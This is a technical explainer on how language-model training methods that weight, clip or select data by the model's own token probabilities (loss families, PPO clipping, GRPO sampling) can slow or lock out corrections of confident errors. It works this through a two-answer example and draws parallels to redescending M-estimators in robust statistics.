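# How Training Methods That Weight Data by a Model's Own Probabilities Can Filter Out Corrections

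## What it means for a model's own probabilities to gate its training

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters to make some tokens more probable and others less. Many training methods now also use the model's own probabilities to decide how much of each adjustment to apply, and most of these methods shrink or discard adjustments toward tokens with a low probability. Developers usually do this to keep training stable and protect the model from bad data. But a correction, meaning a training signal that is right and contradicts the model's current answer, nearly always has a low probability too, so these methods can also weaken or remove the signals that would fix the model's mistakes.

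Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with probability 0.99 and "Canberra" with probability 0.01, and a training example supplies the correct answer, "Canberra". For simplicity, assume each name is a single token and all other tokens have practically zero probability. Whether the model learns the correct answer depends on how the training method uses the 0.01 probability.

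### How hard plain fine-tuning pushes

The network's raw output is a score for each token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Here the logit of "Sydney" exceeds that of "Canberra" by ln 99, or about 4.6, and correcting the model means making the logit of "Canberra" the larger of the two.

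Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on example answers, normally minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, the token that the example asks for. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 and "Sydney" 0.99, the loss is 4.6 when the target is "Canberra" and 0.01 when it is "Sydney". The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_i - 1$ for the target token and $p_i$ for every other token. Training shifts each logit against its gradient and in proportion to it, so when "Canberra" is the target, it gets an upward push of 0.99 and "Sydney" gets a downward push of 0.99. If the target were "Sydney", both pushes would have a size of only 0.01. No push can exceed 1, so an example that corrects the model this way gets nearly the largest push that NLL can give.

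*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He et al., 2026) attributes both the effectiveness and the fragility of fine-tuning to this property. It lets a model quickly learn patterns it would otherwise rarely produce, but it pushes the model just as strongly toward demonstrations that are wrong.

So plain NLL does not filter corrections. Filtering starts when a loss multiplies the push by a further factor. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that for every loss $f(p)$ that depends only on the target's probability $p$, the push on the target's logit is the error, $1 - p$, multiplied by a gate, $-p f'(p)$. For NLL the gate equals 1 at every probability. For the simple loss $1 - p$, the gate equals $p$, so when "Canberra" has a probability of 0.01, the push on it falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. This hundredfold cut may only slow the correction, or, combined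 with other training signals, it may leave the model permanently wrong.

### Learning from scored answers

Reinforcement learning needs no supplied answer. The model (here called the policy) samples several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the worse ones. An answer's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than the average answer to the same prompt. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes it by subtracting the group's mean score from each answer's score. If one of eight sampled answers is "Canberra", scored 1, and the other seven are "Sydney", scored 0, then "Canberra" has an advantage of 0.875 and each "Sydney" has −0.125. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which roughly triples both numbers here. The push on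 the logits is the NLL push for the sampled token times the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses it.

Data is on-policy if the current policy sampled it and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy data includes human writing, the output of other models, and the output of the same model from a few updates ago. Fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations is off-policy, and *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that this causes much of the method's tendency to overfit. Reinforcement learning is on-policy in principle but often slightly off-policy in practice. Trainers commonly split a large batch of answers into mini-batches and update the model after each, as Zheng and colleagues explain, so the later mini-batches come from an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them also compute slightly different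 probabilities for the same token.

The importance ratio measures this gap for each token. It is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If "Canberra" had probability 0.01 when the model sampled it and has 0.013 now, its ratio is 1.3. Multiplying the training signal by this ratio corrects for the stale sample by giving more weight to tokens that have become more likely since sampling and less weight to those that have become less likely.

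### Where a gate can sit

A likelihood gate is any rule that scales, clips or drops a training signal according to the model's own probabilities. The term covers techniques that their inventors describe in quite different terms, such as token weighting, trust regions and data selection. With all of them, the effect of a correction depends on the current probabilities of the model that needs it.

In reinforcement learning, sampling is a built-in gate of this kind. Only answers that the policy produces are scored, and this policy produces "Canberra" about once in a hundred tries.

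With off-policy data, the gate may determine which examples enter the training set at all. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, gather answers to each instruction from several models and keep the one with the highest probability under the model they are about to train. This beat training on the answers of the strongest model in their pool by up to 13.8 percentage points. In that experiment, though, they had first filtered the candidates for valid answers. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) addresses the same selection problem and also requires every candidate's final answer to match the ground truth. With such a filter, the gate only chooses among right answers, so it cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without the filter, the same rule would keep "Sydney" over "Canberra" as the capital of Australia if the model gave "Sydney" the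 higher probability.

The gate can also be a weight on each token. The loss $1 - p$ weights each target token by its probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It computes entropy over the 20 most likely tokens and divides by the maximum, ln 20, to get a weight between 0 and 1. For a split of 0.99 to 0.01, the entropy is 0.056, so the weight is about 0.019. Both rules cut the push on "Canberra" to a fiftieth or less.

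It also matters whether the weights come from the probabilities of the model as it changes or from those of a frozen copy of the original. In the PriFT experiments, Wang and colleagues used the changing model's probabilities to weight tokens and followed the answer tokens of 64 held-out examples, sorted into five groups by their initial rank. Probabilities in the top groups rose to near certainty, while those in the lowest sank toward zero. This is a feedback loop in which tokens with low probabilities get small updates, which keep their probabilities low. Plain NLL training produced a weaker version of the same drift, so the weighting amplified the drift but did not cause all of it.

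Last, a gate may limit how far an update can go. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which removes the incentive to push an importance ratio outside set bounds, such as 0.8 and 1.2. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) distinguishes two related rules for extreme ratios. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, so the model still learns something from the correction, while masked importance sampling discards the update entirely.

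### Why people install gates, and the difficulty they run into

The oldest reason for gating is that demonstrations contain errors, and NLL pushes the model hard toward each of them. In their analysis of gates, Wang and colleagues note that the losses between NLL and $1 - p$ are the same family that earlier researchers studied for its robustness to label noise.

Another reason is that a model fine-tuned on one subject often gets worse at others, which is called forgetting. Diao and colleagues attribute most of it to confident conflicts, which are target tokens that have low probability at positions where the model's entropy is also low. The model's own samples contained few of these, while fine-tuning data from outside contained a prominent cluster of them. Masking the tokens in the bottom 15% on both measures removed most of the forgetting. "Canberra" is a confident conflict by this definition,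 as is the paper's own example, in which the model predicts "ball" but the label is "truncated icosahedron".

In reinforcement learning the main worry is that training falls apart. Schulman and colleagues reported that repeated steps on one batch often cause "destructively large policy updates". On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, their objective scored −0.39 with no clipping or penalty and 0.82 with clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, offer a reason why extreme probabilities are delicate. Moving a probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the whole distribution by at least about

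$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The same small shift costs some 25 times as much at 0.01 as at 0.5. The formula is symmetric, so it costs just as much at 0.99.

These are good reasons, but they all face the same difficulty, which is that a low-probability target may be a mistake in the data or a mistake in the model. It may also be neither, because most sentences have several good continuations, and a label that uses an unusual one isn't correcting anything. Entropy helps separate uncertain predictions from confident ones, but it can't show whether a confident prediction is right.

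Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99. If the label is a different answer with a probability of 0.01, the chance that it is a real correction depends on how often labels are wrong and how often the model is right at that confidence, which the gate doesn't take into account. Say the model is right 99% of the time when it gives an answer 0.99, and 2% of labels are wrong. Then the model is right and the label is wrong in about 2% of those cases, and the model is wrong and the label is right in about 1%, so about one conflict in three is a real correction. If only 0.1% of labels are wrong, about ten conflicts in eleven are corrections. Overconfidence also raises the share. If the model is right only 90% of the time at that confidence, more than four conflicts in five are corrections, even with 2% of labels wrong.

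Experiments support the view that the effect of gating depends on circumstances. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that losses which discount unlikely tokens beat NLL in mathematics, where one of its base models already gave the targets an average probability of 0.81. The same losses did worse than NLL on puzzles that the models had hardly met in pretraining, where the average was near 0.01. In medicine, where it was about 0.50, the choice of loss made little difference. Such averages can guide the choice of loss for a whole subject, but they don't help in the "Canberra" case, where the model makes an isolated error in a subject it mostly gets right, so the average favours the gate.

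### The level of a probability and its change

A gate can respond to the level of a token's probability or to how much that probability has changed since the model sampled the token. People often confuse the two, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. A weight equal to $p$ responds to the level, so it shrinks the update for "Canberra" from the very first step. PPO's clipping responds to the change. At the first step after sampling, the importance ratio is exactly 1 for both "Canberra" at 0.01 and "Sydney" at 0.99, so clipping affects neither. It begins to act only after earlier updates have changed their probabilities, although a bound on the ratio does leave a small probability little room to move in absolute terms.

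Zhang and colleagues found a setting where this distinction determines whether training stays stable. If trainers make a single update per batch of answers, the data is on-policy, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, which relies on clipping, the model improved for a while and then collapsed. Training stayed stable with their replacement, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization, which gates on the level and drops the most probable answers, those whose tokens have an average probability above roughly 0.86.

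In the running example, that rule keeps the rare "Canberra" with its full reward and drops every "Sydney", along with the penalty for being wrong. Penalties make up a large part of what the gate removes. On Countdown it blocked 24.7% of all training tokens. Of these, 45.1% had a negative advantage, 6.1% had a positive one, and the rest had an advantage of zero and so gave no training signal. When the team kept the penalties and blocked only the rewards for high-probability answers, training collapsed again. They suspect this is because a failed answer's penalty falls on all its tokens, including many that were correct and that the model rightly gave a high probability. Even a gate that favours unlikely answers can therefore block a correction when the correction is a penalty on the usual answer.

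## How a weight that depends on probability slows or blocks a correction

NLL and the loss $1 - p$ belong to one family, which Li and colleagues use in *Beyond Log Likelihood*:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The developer chooses the number $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 the loss becomes NLL, and $\alpha = 1$ gives $1 - p$, also known as "minus p" because the constant 1 has no effect on training. The push on the target's logit has the size

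$$p^\alpha (1 - p)$$

The factor $1 - p$ is the NLL push and $p^\alpha$ is the gate. When "Canberra" has probability 0.01, setting $\alpha = 2$ lowers the gate to 0.0001. The product of the two factors is largest at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is one half for $\alpha = 1$ and two thirds for $\alpha = 2$. So when $\alpha$ is above 1, training pushes hardest on targets that already have more than half of the probability. Lin and Ie note in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) that generalized cross-entropy is an earlier version of this weighting.

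### How long a correction takes

The hundredfold cut at $\alpha = 1$ doesn't make the whole correction a hundred times slower, because the push grows as the probability rises. To find the actual time, take a question with two possible answers and let $z$ be the lead of the right answer's logit over the wrong one's, so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Treat $z$ as the only parameter, and let training move it continuously at a speed equal to the push:

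$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p^\alpha (1-p)$$

Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the probability itself moves at the speed

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^{1+\alpha}(1-p)^2$$

and the time to climb from a starting value $p_0$ to one half is

$$T = \int_{p_0}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{p^{1+\alpha}(1-p)^2}$$

Lin and Ie work with the same integral for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At the two ends of that range it has a simple solution:

$$\alpha = 0: \quad T = \left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{1/2}$$

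$$\alpha = 1: \quad T = \left[2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{1/2}$$

From 0.01, NLL needs about 5.6 units of time and $\alpha = 1$ needs about 108. From 0.0001 the figures are 10.2 and 10,017. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. (If the two logits were separate parameters, both would move and every time would halve.)

| $\alpha$ | Push on a target at 0.01 | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.0001 to 0.5 |
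|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (NLL) | 0.99 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 20.8 | 201 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 108 | 10,017 |
| 2 | 0.000099 | 5,209 | about 50 million |

The term $1/p$ accounts for nearly all of the gap between NLL and $\alpha = 1$. Making the right answer ten times less likely at the start adds about 2.3 units under NLL but multiplies the time by about ten under $\alpha = 1$. Most of the wait under $\alpha = 1$ comes early. The step from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 51 of the 108 units needed to reach 0.5, compared with 0.7 units for the same step under NLL. Above 0.5 the gate has little effect, and going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes 103 units under NLL and 108 under $\alpha = 1$.

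Lin and Ie prove that this pattern also holds beyond the two-answer set-up. For a single example and any differentiable model in which the gradient of $\ln p$ stays within fixed bounds, the time grows like $\ln(1/p_0)$ under NLL and like $p_0^{-\alpha}/\alpha$ for $0 < \alpha \le 1$.

Raising the learning rate doesn't undo the gate, because it scales the push from every example equally. Under NLL, a target with probability 0.01 gets twice the push of a target with probability 0.5, while under $\alpha = 1$ it gets a twenty-fifth. Multiplying all pushes by a hundred leaves that ratio unchanged. Lin and Ie make the same point about Adam and similar optimizers, which rescale updates for each parameter but not for each example.

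They trained a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, on three question-answering benchmarks in runs of fixed length. They didn't tell the model what the task was or how to format the answer, so the estimated probability of the required output started at $10^{-8}$ or less. At $10^{-8}$, the formula gives a waiting time of about 400 units for $\alpha = 0.25$ and 20,000 for $\alpha = 0.5$. The model learned all three benchmarks with $\alpha = 0.25$, but every run with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above finished with a score of zero.

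### When training leads back to the error

So far every label has been right, and each of these losses gets there eventually. Now suppose that the question appears many times in the training data, and that a share $q$ of its labels give the right answer while the rest give the wrong one. The two groups of labels push in opposite directions:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = q\,p^\alpha(1-p) - (1-q)(1-p)^\alpha p$$

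For three values of $\alpha$ this simplifies to

$$\alpha = 0: \ q - p \qquad \alpha = 1: \ (2q-1)\,p(1-p) \qquad \alpha = 2: \ p(1-p)\,\bigl(p - (1-q)\bigr)$$

Under NLL, the model settles at $p = q$. If 90% of the labels are right, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in 6.4 units and levels off at 0.9. The model's most likely answer is then right, but 10% of its sampled answers are wrong, the same error rate as in the labels.

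Under $\alpha = 1$, the direction depends only on whether $q$ is above one half. The model always ends up giving all the probability to the majority label, wherever it starts. The correction is slow, though, taking 135 units to go from 0.01 to one half.

At $\alpha = 2$, the direction depends on where the model starts, because $p = 1 - q$ is an unstable equilibrium. When 90% of the labels are right, this point is at $p = 0.1$. A model that starts above 0.1 goes to the right answer, and one that starts below 0.1 goes to the wrong answer, even though nine in ten labels contradict it.

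Nine labels in ten say "Canberra", but the model gives it a probability of only 0.01, so the gate shrinks each of their pushes to a ten-thousandth of its size. The tenth label says "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.99, so its gate is 0.98 and its push is barely reduced. That push is small to begin with because the probability of "Sydney" is already so high, but it is still eleven times as large as the other nine combined.

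The outcome turns on how fast the two pushes fade as $p$ approaches 0. The wrong labels' push fades in proportion to $p$ and the right labels' push in proportion to $p^\alpha$. With $\alpha$ below 1 the right labels' push fades more slowly and always wins in the end. With $\alpha$ above 1 it fades faster, and below some threshold it loses. In general the balance lies where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

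For $\alpha$ below 1, this is a stable resting point, at 0.988 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 90% of labels are right. For $\alpha$ above 1, it is the threshold. With the same labels, the threshold is 0.012 for $\alpha = 1.5$, 0.25 for $\alpha = 3$ and 0.44 for $\alpha = 10$, the largest value tried in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. As $\alpha$ grows further, the threshold approaches one half, and training reinforces whichever answer is already more probable. Training that only minimises entropy, without labels, also has a threshold of one half. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* shows in a two-answer model that minimising entropy strengthens helpful features when the right answer is more probable and harmful features when it is less probable.

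A hard cut-off also has a threshold. One of the losses in *Beyond Log Likelihood* is NLL applied only to targets with a probability of at least 0.2. If the right answer starts below 0.2, its labels have no effect, while the wrong answer is above 0.8 and its labels count in full. Any wrong labels then lower the right answer's probability further, and if there are none, it doesn't change. Cleaner data doesn't lower this threshold, whereas the threshold for $\alpha = 2$ falls to 0.01 when 99% of labels are right.

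These cases show two kinds of harm, slow-downs and lock-ins. In a slow-down, the correction takes much longer to learn, but training still moves toward it. In a lock-in, the model never learns the correction because training leads back to the error. The loss $1 - p$ produces only slow-downs in this model. So does $\alpha = 2$ as long as every label is right, and "Canberra" then rises from 0.01 to one half in 5,209 units. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* shows why a non-negative weight alone can't cause a lock-in, since it can shrink the push toward a target but can't reverse it. In this model, the push back toward the error comes from the wrong labels.

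A slow-down and a lock-in can look the same in a short run, although more training will fix the slow-down and make the lock-in worse. With 90% correct labels, the lock-in under $\alpha = 2$ is so gradual that the probability of "Canberra" takes about 1,090 units to fall from 0.01 to 0.005. In the slow-down under $\alpha = 1$, a correct answer that starts at 0.0001 has risen only to about 0.00011 after 1,000 units. In both cases, a developer would see a model that still gives the wrong answer and has barely changed.

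### What the gate gives in return

The same slowness protects a model that is already right. When a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.9 under NLL but keeps rising to 1 under $\alpha = 1$. Lin and Ie show that the protection and the delay come from the same factor. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the time a model needs to absorb wrong labels scales with the same power of the small starting probability as the time it needs to learn a correction, but is also divided by the share of wrong labels. A developer therefore can't choose $\alpha$ to slow the absorption of wrong labels without also slowing the learning of corrections.

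An intermediate value of $\alpha$ can still be a good compromise. Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the training answers in FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial data, with answers from other examples. The model's single-answer accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% with $\alpha = 0$, but only from 30.5% to 29.6% with $\alpha = 0.25$. The 30.5% is an average over three runs and the other figures come from single runs, but the gap is large and in the predicted direction.

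### What a two-answer model leaves out

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. If the model spreads its remaining probability over many of them, the correct token can become the most likely well before its probability reaches one half, so the times above overstate the wait. They are most accurate when the model is confident in a single wrong answer, as with "Sydney".

The toy model also has no shared parameters, while in a language model every update changes the predictions for other inputs. Examples about the Australian parliament might raise the probability of "Canberra" without any contribution from the gated label, and examples about Sydney might lower it. Lin and Ie prove that such interference can't make learning exceed their speed limit, but their proof assumes that every example starts with a low probability, and the easiest example sets the limit. The proof therefore doesn't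 rule out that other examples could quickly help correct an isolated error in a subject the model otherwise knows well. Lin and Ie also note that conflicting examples can slow learning under any of these losses.

The effect also depends on whether the weight uses the probability of the whole answer, as in Lin and Ie, or of each token, as in Li and colleagues. If an answer has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.03. At $\alpha = 1$, the gate is therefore about 0.03 when applied to the whole answer and 0.5 when applied to each token separately.

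The weight may also come from a frozen copy of the original model, so that it doesn't grow as the model learns. With $\alpha = 1$ and all labels correct, "Canberra" then needs about 560 units to get from 0.01 to one half, compared with 108 when the weight grows. With 90% of labels correct, it never reaches one half. The frozen weights are 0.01 for "Canberra" and 0.99 for "Sydney", so the pushes from correct and incorrect labels balance when the probability of "Canberra" is 0.083. Freezing the weights can therefore block a correction that would otherwise only be slow, although it also stops a falling probability from shrinking its own updates.

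The comparison of how fast opposing pushes fade should carry over to a real training run, because it depends only on the form of the loss. The exact times and thresholds are not forecasts for such a run.

### How often a disagreement is a correction

Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how often the label is right when it disagrees with the model. The earlier estimates for a model that is 99% sure of its answer are cases of a general formula. Suppose the model errs on a share $e$ of questions and the labels on a share $n$, independently of each other. With two possible answers they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so among the disagreements the label is right in a share

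$$\frac{e(1-n)}{e(1-n) + (1-e)n}$$

If the model errs 5% of the time and the labels 10%, the label is right in 32% of disagreements. If the model errs 30% of the time and the labels 2%, it is right in 95%. The share passes one half exactly when $e$ exceeds $n$. This fits a simple count of errors. A model that copied every label would have the labels' error rate, and a model that ignored every disagreement would keep its own, so copying pays if the labels are better than the model. (With more than two answers both can be wrong in different ways, which lowers the two shares to 31% and 94%.)

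The rate $e$ has to describe the cases that the gate affects, not the model's average over a whole subject.

The formula also shows that the right cut-off depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gives a probability of 0.2 are right 20% of the time. If the model gives a label probability $p$, the formula then holds with $p$ in place of $e$, and the label is more likely right than wrong when $p$ is above $n$. A cut-off at 0.2 therefore suits data in which 20% of the labels are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 has an 84% chance of being right, but this cut-off would still remove it.

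The threshold for $\alpha = 2$ is $1 - q$, the labels' error rate, so it is the same break-even point. But that point applies to a single label, and several independent labels are stronger evidence than one. When 90% of labels are right, a lead of three labels for "Canberra" should raise its probability from 0.01 to about 0.88. The $\alpha = 2$ loss never combines evidence this way, so even a thousand such labels don't move the threshold. Repeating one label over many passes through the data is different because the repeats add no new evidence.

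The weakest assumption is that the model's errors and the label's errors are independent. People and models tend to find the same questions hard, and a label written by another model may share the trained model's misconceptions. If $c$ is the share of questions on which the model and the label are wrong in the same way, the label is right in a share $(e-c)/(e+n-2c)$ of disagreements. More overlap moves this share further from one half. In the example with 5% and 10% errors, an overlap of 3% lowers it from 32% to 22%, and in the example with 30% and 2%, an overlap of 1.5% raises it from 95% to 98%. No choice of loss can correct the shared errors, because the label agrees with the model on those questions.

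### The precedent in robust statistics

Statisticians faced this problem decades ago when they tried to keep bad measurements from distorting an estimate. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, considered it normal for 5–10% of the measurements in a data set to be wrong. One of his examples is a set of ten differences between the effects of two sleeping drugs. Nine lie between 0 and 2.4 and the tenth is 4.6, which gives a mean of 1.58 and a median of 1.30.

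Many robust methods are M-estimators. These pick the value at which the pulls of all the data points cancel out, and they differ in how a point's pull depends on its distance from that value. For the mean, the pull grows with distance without limit. Peter Huber's version caps it. Hampel proposed letting it fall smoothly back to zero, so that very distant points have no influence. An estimator of this kind gives 1.29 on the sleep data. John Tukey's biweight also does this. If $r$ is a point's distance divided by a chosen limit, its pull is proportional to $r(1 - r^2)^2$ up to $r = 1$ and zero beyond that.

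Statisticians call an estimator redescending if a data point's influence falls back toward zero as the point becomes more extreme. NLL resembles Huber's rule, because the size of its gradient on a logit grows as the target gets less likely but never exceeds 1. Multiplying that gradient by $p^\alpha$ makes it redescend toward zero for very unlikely targets.

Redescending can help when the bad data lean to one side. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, show that the median and Huber's estimator then miss the true value even with unlimited data, while Tukey's redescending estimator converges to it. Label errors often lean to one side too, for instance when annotators share a misconception, and capping each wrong label's influence may not be enough in those cases.

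The drawback is that the estimate can depend on where the calculation starts. Suppose nine readings are 10 and one is 0, and we use Tukey's rule with a limit of 5. A calculation that starts at 10 ignores the 0 and stays at 10, but one that starts at 0 also stays there, because the other nine readings are too far away to count. The second result is the same kind of lock-in that occurs below the 0.2 cut-off.

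Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, notes that redescending losses are never convex and calls bad local optima "the bane" of nonconvex M-estimators. Freedman and Diaconis (1982), in *On Inconsistent M-Estimators*, give examples where a nonconvex estimator produces the wrong value on data with several peaks, however large the sample. The problem may also grow with the number of dimensions. In *Robust classification via MOM minimization* (2018), a classifier trained with Tukey's loss did badly on data with 200 dimensions, perhaps because it got stuck in local minima.

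Hampel also compared smooth rules with hard ones that reject any point beyond some distance. Both did about equally well when the bad points lay far from the rest. The hard rules did considerably worse when the data had somewhat more points at moderate distances than a normal distribution, which made good and bad points hard to tell apart. Fine-tuning data is closer to the second case because it contains unlikely but acceptable wordings, and this counts against sharp cut-offs. Hampel added that a program should list the outliers separately. For a language model, that would mean logging the targets that the gate suppresses so that someone can check whether they are corrections.

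The standard remedy is to start from a sound estimate. Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, introduced MM-estimates, which start with a fit that can withstand bad values in up to half of the data, estimate the typical size of the errors, and then apply a redescending rule. Loh's version first minimises Huber's convex loss and starts the redescending stage from the result. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) instead uses annealing, a global search technique, to avoid getting trapped near a poor starting point. A good start is harder to find in large models. A common method fits many small random subsets of the data in the hope that one contains no outliers, but Valdora, Agostinelli and Yohai (2017), in *Robust Estimation in High Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, point out that this requires an infeasible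 number of subsets when there are many parameters.

In fine-tuning, the starting estimate is the pretrained model. It serves the same purpose as Yohai's first stage where it is mostly right. But where it is confidently wrong, the gate still weights each label by the probability the model assigns it, so the labels that would correct the error get little weight.

Developers can copy the two-stage remedy by training with NLL first and gating later. In the two-answer model with 90% right labels, NLL needs only 2.8 units to raise "Canberra" from 0.01 to 0.1, and from just above that point, $\alpha = 2$ will raise it the rest of the way. Lin and Ie interpret the usual recipe for reasoning models, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, as a similar switch from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. The weakness is in the first stage, because NLL learns a wrong label as readily as a right one, whereas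 Yohai's initial fit is robust. If a question has only one label and that label is wrong, the NLL stage can teach the model the error, and the gate will then hinder its correction.

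## Why a model cannot be rewarded for an answer it never gives

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to choose the loss $1 - p$, because sampling has the same effect. Suppose a grader gives "Canberra" a score of 1 and every other answer 0. The policy's expected score is then $p$, the probability of "Canberra", and training on the policy's own samples on average follows the gradient

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$$

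NLL training on the right answer follows $\nabla \ln p$, so the expected push in reinforcement learning is the NLL push times $p$, the same as with the loss "minus p". If updates follow this average, $p$ again takes 108 units to rise from 0.01 to one half, compared with 5.6 under NLL.

This gate makes the push rare instead of weak. When the policy does sample "Canberra", the push is nearly full-sized. With 16 samples per prompt, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - (1-p)^{16}$:

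| Probability of the right answer | Visits to the prompt that produce it | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 7 visits |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 625 visits |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 62,500 visits |

Penalizing the wrong answer doesn't solve this problem, even though the policy gives that answer almost every time. Suppose "Sydney" scores −1 and "Canberra" 0, and training uses these scores directly. Each sampled "Sydney" then pushes "Canberra" up by only 0.01, because the gradient for a token with probability 0.99 is that small, and the expected total is the same as before. With more than two answers, a penalty also raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so an answer with a probability near zero gains almost nothing.

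In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained models on only their right answers or only their wrong ones. Training on right answers quickly lowered entropy, while training on wrong answers kept it higher and produced more new word sequences. Those sequences weren't necessarily correct, though. One model trained only on its wrong answers ended up writing garbled text, as probability kept moving to irrelevant tokens.

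### How long the wait can be

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved how fast such training converges in an idealised case. Each answer has its own logit, rewards lie between 0 and 1, one answer is best, and every update uses the exact expected gradient, so luck in sampling plays no part. With a learning rate of 0.4, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward after $t$ updates is at most

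$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. Since $c$ is always above zero, the policy does get there in the end. But if $c$ is 0.0001, the bound only drops below 1, and so only starts to say anything, after 100 million updates. This is a worst case. In the two-answer model the wait grows like $1/p$, not $1/p^2$.

The best answer can also lose probability before it gains any. Mei and colleagues tried three answers worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best answer. Each logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so after the swap the second-best answer's logit initially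 rises more than four times as fast as the best one's. Once the second-best answer dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best answer's reward is only about 0.1 higher. The policy can get stuck this way when a grader gives partial credit, but not when it gives 1 to a single right answer and 0 to the rest.

Training can be much slower on tasks with many successive decisions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems on which the same method needs exponential time or longer, even with exact gradients, because the best action's probability gets close to zero.

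Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result that covers real language models. For a given prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times $\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The constant depends on the answer's length and on how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. If nearly all the model's answers score about the same, the gradient nearly vanishes, however low that score is. Razin and colleagues expect this to happen when trainers want to "reverse an existing behavior", which is what a correction does.

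To test whether sampling caused the failure, they also ran experiments without it. They first trained small classifiers to spread their probability over a few labels per example, then changed the correct label to one outside that set. There were few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly, so no sampling was needed. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly. For linear models with unrelated inputs and a small learning rate, they proved that the learning time grows at least like $1/\sigma^2$ for reinforcement learning and at most like $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training. With pass/fail scores, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so this is the same contrast between $1/p$ and $\ln(1/p)$ as in the two-answer model.

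On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a small language model reached a training reward of 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus didn't help. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, led to 96% of the final reward that the full phase gave.

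### When every answer in a group fails

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) points out that if all the answers GRPO samples for a prompt score 0, the group's mean is also 0, and so is every advantage. The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, so even a wrong answer sampled 16 times gets no penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the update toward a rare correct answer. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, its advantage rises from 0.94 to 3.9. But this factor is the same for every answer rare enough to appear at most once per group, so the expected update toward such an answer still shrinks in proportion to its probability $p$.

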